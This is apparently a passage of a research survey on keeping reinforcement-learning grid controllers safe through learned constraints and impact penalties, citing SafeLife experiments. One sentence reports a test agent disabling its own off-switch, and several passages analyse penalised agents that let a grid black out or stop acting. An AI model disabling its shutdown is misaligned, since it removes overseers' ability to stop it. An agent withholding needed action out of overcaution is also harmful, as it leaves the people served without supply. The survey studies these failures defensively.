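The hardest objection is that people cannot judge effects they do not see. Someone who compares an ordinary day under the cost-only schedule with one under the secure schedule sees demand met on both, and may well prefer the cheaper. A designer can simulate the loss of A on each day and show the shortfalls, but a designer who knows to do that already knows the requirement and could write it down. The comparison would then mainly help decide how much the requirement is worth.

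Requirements for fast dynamics seem impossible to learn from people. A battery whose control rule makes the frequency oscillate can go wrong within a fifth of a second, which is too fast for any operator to observe or act on. Operators' behaviour therefore contains no information about how to keep such a controller stable, and that requirement has to come from engineering analysis.

### Tests on power grids

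As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested inverse constrained reinforcement learning, preference-based constraints or reward repair on a grid controller. A lack of expert data is probably not the main reason, since *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Deregulated Power Market* (2022) reports that such data are easier to obtain for power dispatch than for electricity markets, where much of the data is confidential.

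Some grid research comes close to learning requirements from people. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) trains a controller partly to imitate a fixed set of expert actions, alongside a separate safety classifier. The expert actions save the controller from solving an optimal power flow problem as it learns, so they probably come from an optimiser. If so, they cannot contain knowledge that only human operators have. Malik describes studies with operators in the loop as a step still to come before deployment.

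Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025) ran the closest test of constraint inference itself in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*. They generated 100 examples of least-cost dispatch on an invented grid with five regions, three power plants and five lines. They then gave an algorithm the demands, costs and plant outputs to work out where the lines were. It took 23.5 seconds to find a network that explained every example exactly.

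The recovered network had four lines instead of five. This did not change the cheapest dispatch in those examples, but it could greatly affect N-1 security. Connecting five regions takes at least four lines, so if the recovered network connects them all, losing any line splits it. Five lines that connect the same regions include a loop, and the grid stays connected if it loses one line from that loop. The examples came from a solver that was optimal by construction, with known costs and no noise, which is better data than any control room could supply.

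## Penalising change when the harm has not been named

Feedback from people helps only with requirements that somebody follows or notices. For the others, a designer can try adding an impact penalty to the objective. This penalises changing the world or closing off options in general, so the designer does not have to say which changes would be harmful.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two choices. At each step the agent receives

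$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is the baseline, the state to compare with, and $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of a deviation.

### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the dish once the customer has eaten it, so the penalised agent took it off the belt. A power grid also changes constantly without any action by the controller, so with this baseline, a controller that started at midnight would be penalised for the morning rise in demand.

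Another baseline is inaction, the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But in a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counted as a change, so the agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a grid controller rewarded at the moment it reconnects a town might disconnect the town again afterwards.

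*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction, a baseline that compares each action with doing nothing for that one step from the agent's current state. The agent is penalised only once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing it. This baseline avoided both errors in the restaurant and vase tests.

### How to measure the difference

Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach other states:

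$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

The sum runs over all states $x$. $R(s;x)$ is $\gamma_r^N$ if the agent needs $N$ steps to get from $s$ to $x$, and zero if it can never get there, where $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor.

Suppose a controller acts every five minutes and $\gamma_r = 0.99$. If it opens a line, it can close the line again one step later, so the reachability of the original state falls only from 1 to 0.99. If it shuts down a power station that takes eight hours to restart, returning to the original state takes 96 steps and reachability falls to 0.38. The penalty is therefore much larger for the change that takes longer to reverse.

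Attainable utility preservation replaces states with auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but pays for changing how well it could achieve them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $\lambda$ is the weight, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$. Turner and colleagues hoped that if an agent stayed able to achieve many arbitrary goals, it would also stay able to achieve the one its designer failed to write down. In one of their small test worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

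Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes more able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. In their tests, the version that penalised only losses did disable the switch. This argument for penalising gains is weaker for a battery controller that can set only its own power output.

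### A grid that blacks out if the controller does nothing

Suppose a generator has tripped and the grid will black out unless a battery injects power. One auxiliary goal, keeping a hospital supplied, has a value of 0 if the controller does nothing and 9 if it saves the grid. A penalty on any change in this value would therefore be 9 for saving the grid. If saving the grid has a reward of 5 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the controller scores −4 for saving the grid and 0 for doing nothing, so it lets the grid fail.

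The scaling in the formula can make this worse, because it divides by the value after inaction. The scaled penalty for the rescue is 89 if that value is 0.1, and undefined if it is 0. Turner and colleagues also let designers divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which avoids this problem.

A penalty that counts only lost value doesn't penalise preventing the blackout, but it doesn't penalise letting it happen either, because inaction always matches the inaction baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) accept this in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, on the grounds that an agent doesn't cause the bad outcomes of a default course of action. That is reasonable for a household robot, but a frequency controller is meant to change the default outcome.

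The table adds a rescue that drains the battery and leaves the hospital goal worth only 4. It also shows a different baseline, the conventional rule that injects power in proportion to the frequency deviation. We assume this rule would have saved the grid and left the goal worth 8.

| Action | Value of goal | Any change from inaction | Loss from inaction | Any change from conventional rule | Loss from conventional rule |
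|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rescue, battery drained | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Rescue, reserve kept | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With inaction as the baseline, a penalty on any change favours the worse of the two rescues, and a penalty on losses scores them equally. The 2018 study by Krakovna and colleagues gives a similar example, in which an agent is driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent stopped acting at any point, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. With the conventional rule as the baseline, both penalties rank the three actions correctly.

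Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, regard designing safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using these penalties there. They note that experts could write a safe policy by hand, but that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Grid engineers are better placed than most because they already have conventional controllers to use as baselines. But the penalty would not discourage the learned controller from causing harm that the baseline also causes, such as draining the battery.

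### Experiments in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced SafeLife, the simulated world in which experimenters can withhold the penalty for damage. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent builds patterns and may also have to remove unwanted ones, but it should leave green cells undisturbed. To score side effects, the experimenters run the world for 1,000 further steps with and without the agent's interference and measure how far the cells would have to move to turn one result into the other. The score is 0 if there is no damage and 1 if the agent destroys every green cell.

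Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They tested the agents on 100 levels of each kind, ten times per level.

| Task | Penalty weight | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of randomly growing patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, static world | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Build, static world | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
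| Build, static world | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove, with random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove, with random growth | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove, with random growth | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the static world, the penalty reduced damage but made the agent somewhat worse at its task. Where patterns grew by themselves, a penalty weight of 0.5 barely protected the green cells and made the agent destroy the new growth, because the penalty applied to any departure from the starting state. (Even an agent that touches nothing scores about 0.1 in the last column.) Destroying the new growth is the sushi problem in a larger world, and it is a strong reason not to use a starting-state baseline for a grid.

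*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. Raising that number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then trained on its real task while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

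| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build, easier levels | 28% | Higher |
| Build, more green cells to disturb | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with random growth | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove, easier levels | About 75% | About the same |

This is impressive for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. Agents trained with a simpler penalty on changed cells did less damage in two of the static tasks, but usually earned no reward when there was random growth. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because agents were tested on the levels they had trained on. On another set of easier building levels, the same settings left just over half the side effects instead of 28%. Four or eight auxiliary goals also worked less well than one, and the researchers could not explain why.

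Training an agent for longer does not reliably make it safer. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh trained agents on the building task for 5, 10 or 30 million steps without any penalty, then tested each on 13,000 episodes of varying difficulty.

| Agent | Training steps (millions) | Episodes passed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 | 4% | 0.229 |
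| DQN | 10 | 10% | 0.268 |
| DQN | 30 | 30% | 0.247 |
| PPO | 5 | 68% | 0.324 |
| PPO | 10 | 68% | 0.241 |
| PPO | 30 | 71% | 0.243 |
| Random actions | – | 10% | 0.688 |

PPO's side effects fell between 5 and 10 million steps and then stayed flat, while DQN's rose slightly and then fell back. The least harmful agent was also nearly useless at the task. For the more capable agents, side effects were worst in episodes with middling rewards. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agent only partly knew what to do in those episodes. These results don't contradict the theorem on incomplete objectives, because the theorem concerns full optimisation and an agent that fails three episodes in ten is far from fully optimised.

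### Choosing goals and coping with a large system

Lindner and colleagues object that attainable utility preservation still requires someone to specify the tasks an agent might want to do later. Choosing goals at random avoids this, but those goals may not depend on what matters. In the two-generator example, moving all the load to generator A is quick to reverse, so most goals lose almost nothing. Suppose A fails once every 1,000 hours, and an auxiliary goal loses all of its 9 points if A fails without cover. An hour without cover then lowers the goal's expected value by only 0.009.

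A goal that begins with A already out of service would show the full loss, but only a designer who already knew the requirement would write such a goal. Turner and colleagues suggest a more promising source of goals in other tasks the agent has already learned. A controller trained to restore supply after an outage would do better with spare capacity, even if its designers never thought about reserve. Using that task as an auxiliary goal might therefore protect reserve during normal operation.

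Continuous states are a serious problem for relative reachability, which in its exact form compares every pair of states. Rounding the voltage at each of 14 buses to one of ten levels gives $10^{14}$ states. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a smaller set of representative states. Attainable utility preservation scales better because it needs only one learned value function for each goal. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also uses SafeLife, notes that earlier work on both measures was generally limited to simple grid worlds.

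A grid can also be so sensitive that almost any action leaves it in a different state than doing nothing would. Lindner and colleagues warn that a penalty on change then either stops the agent from acting or, if its weight is low, fails to separate real harm from ordinary variation. Coarser measurements help somewhat, such as recording whether each voltage is within limits instead of its exact value.

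A comparison that changes one controller at a time can miss harm that several controllers cause together. Suppose 100 batteries each add 1 MW to a line with 50 MW of spare capacity. The line would still be overloaded if any one of them did nothing, so none is penalised. Comparing their joint action with a joint baseline would reveal the overload, but someone would have to coordinate the calculation. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri describe a related failure of the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues, which rewards an agent for staying able to do tasks that would have been possible by default. If another agent would wreck the world by default, no such tasks remain and the method gives no protection.

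### Effects that arrive later

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed harm. Once an agent has dropped a vase, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline also includes a broken vase. The usual fix is to simulate a period of inaction after both the action and the baseline, and compare the results. On a power grid that needs continuous control, both simulations may end in a blackout, which hides any difference between the action and the baseline. The simulations would have to use a competent controller instead of inaction.

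Even with accurate simulations, an agent may have no incentive to prevent the delayed effects of its own actions. In an example from the 2020 study by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it. A grid controller that opens a line for maintenance could likewise have no incentive to close the line before the evening peak.

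Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode. This restores the agent's incentive to close the door, but also its incentive to put the vase back on the belt. Rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays complete can prevent it from putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no point of completion, which is true of frequency control, and they consider the problem unsolved.

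### Setting the weight

A penalty has no effect if its weight is too low and stops the agent from acting if its weight is too high, and there may be no good value in between. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in one SafeLife task, performance dropped quickly once the weight passed about 0.35, and safety improved only after performance had collapsed. *RLVP* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which agents trained on a penalty with no reward for the outcome never succeeded at their task.

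Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is cautious for a robot that is harmless when idle, but not for a controller that must act to prevent a blackout. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues instead chose the weight that scored best on the designer's true preferences. A designer who has not named the harm cannot calculate that score, so the experiments show what well-tuned penalties can do without showing how to tune them.

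In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the penalty weight during operation, raising it after harm and lowering it otherwise. Their method kept harm close to a chosen rate in coding tasks and text games, which are much richer than the earlier test worlds. It requires someone to recognise harm once it has happened, and its guarantee assumes that a high enough weight makes the agent safe. If a power grid is failing and the baseline is to do nothing, each blackout would raise the weight and make the controller even less likely to prevent the next one.

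Other recent work changes what the penalty covers. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only negative effects, so it would not penalise a rescue. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalises a named harm, in which one language-model agent does another a favour that hurts an absent team. The share of harmful favours in its test cases fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 concerns infrastructure.

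### What a penalty could add to explicit constraints

A grid controller may already have constraints on voltage, line loading, reserve and N-1 security. An impact penalty could still help it choose between actions that satisfy all of them at about the same cost. For example, the controller would turn down a flexible power station rather than shut down one that takes eight hours to restart, even if nobody had written a rule about restart times.

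The penalty would be less effective against harms that are, in theory, quick to reverse. Opening the second line to a town lowers the reachability of the original state by only 0.01, even though it removes N-1 security. The penalty also can't protect anything missing from the model. For instance, it would penalise tap-changer wear only if the state included a count of movements. The constraints should take priority over the penalty, so that it never discourages an action needed to keep the grid running.

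The benchmark that Marchesini and colleagues built with grid operators would suit a test of penalties for change, because it includes batteries and random line failures, and doing nothing can end in a blackout. A researcher could train four controllers with the same reward and constraints. One would have no extra penalty, and another would receive a fixed penalty for every action. The other two would use attainable utility preservation, one with inaction as the baseline and one with the operators' existing rules.

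Training would leave out both battery wear and N-1 security. The researcher would tune each penalty's weight on battery wear alone, then count the single failures that would cut off customers under each controller. N-1 security would stand in for a harm that nobody has named, because it would play no part in choosing the weights. The impact penalty would be worth its complexity if it left fewer such failures than the fixed charge did, at the same operating cost and without causing more blackouts.
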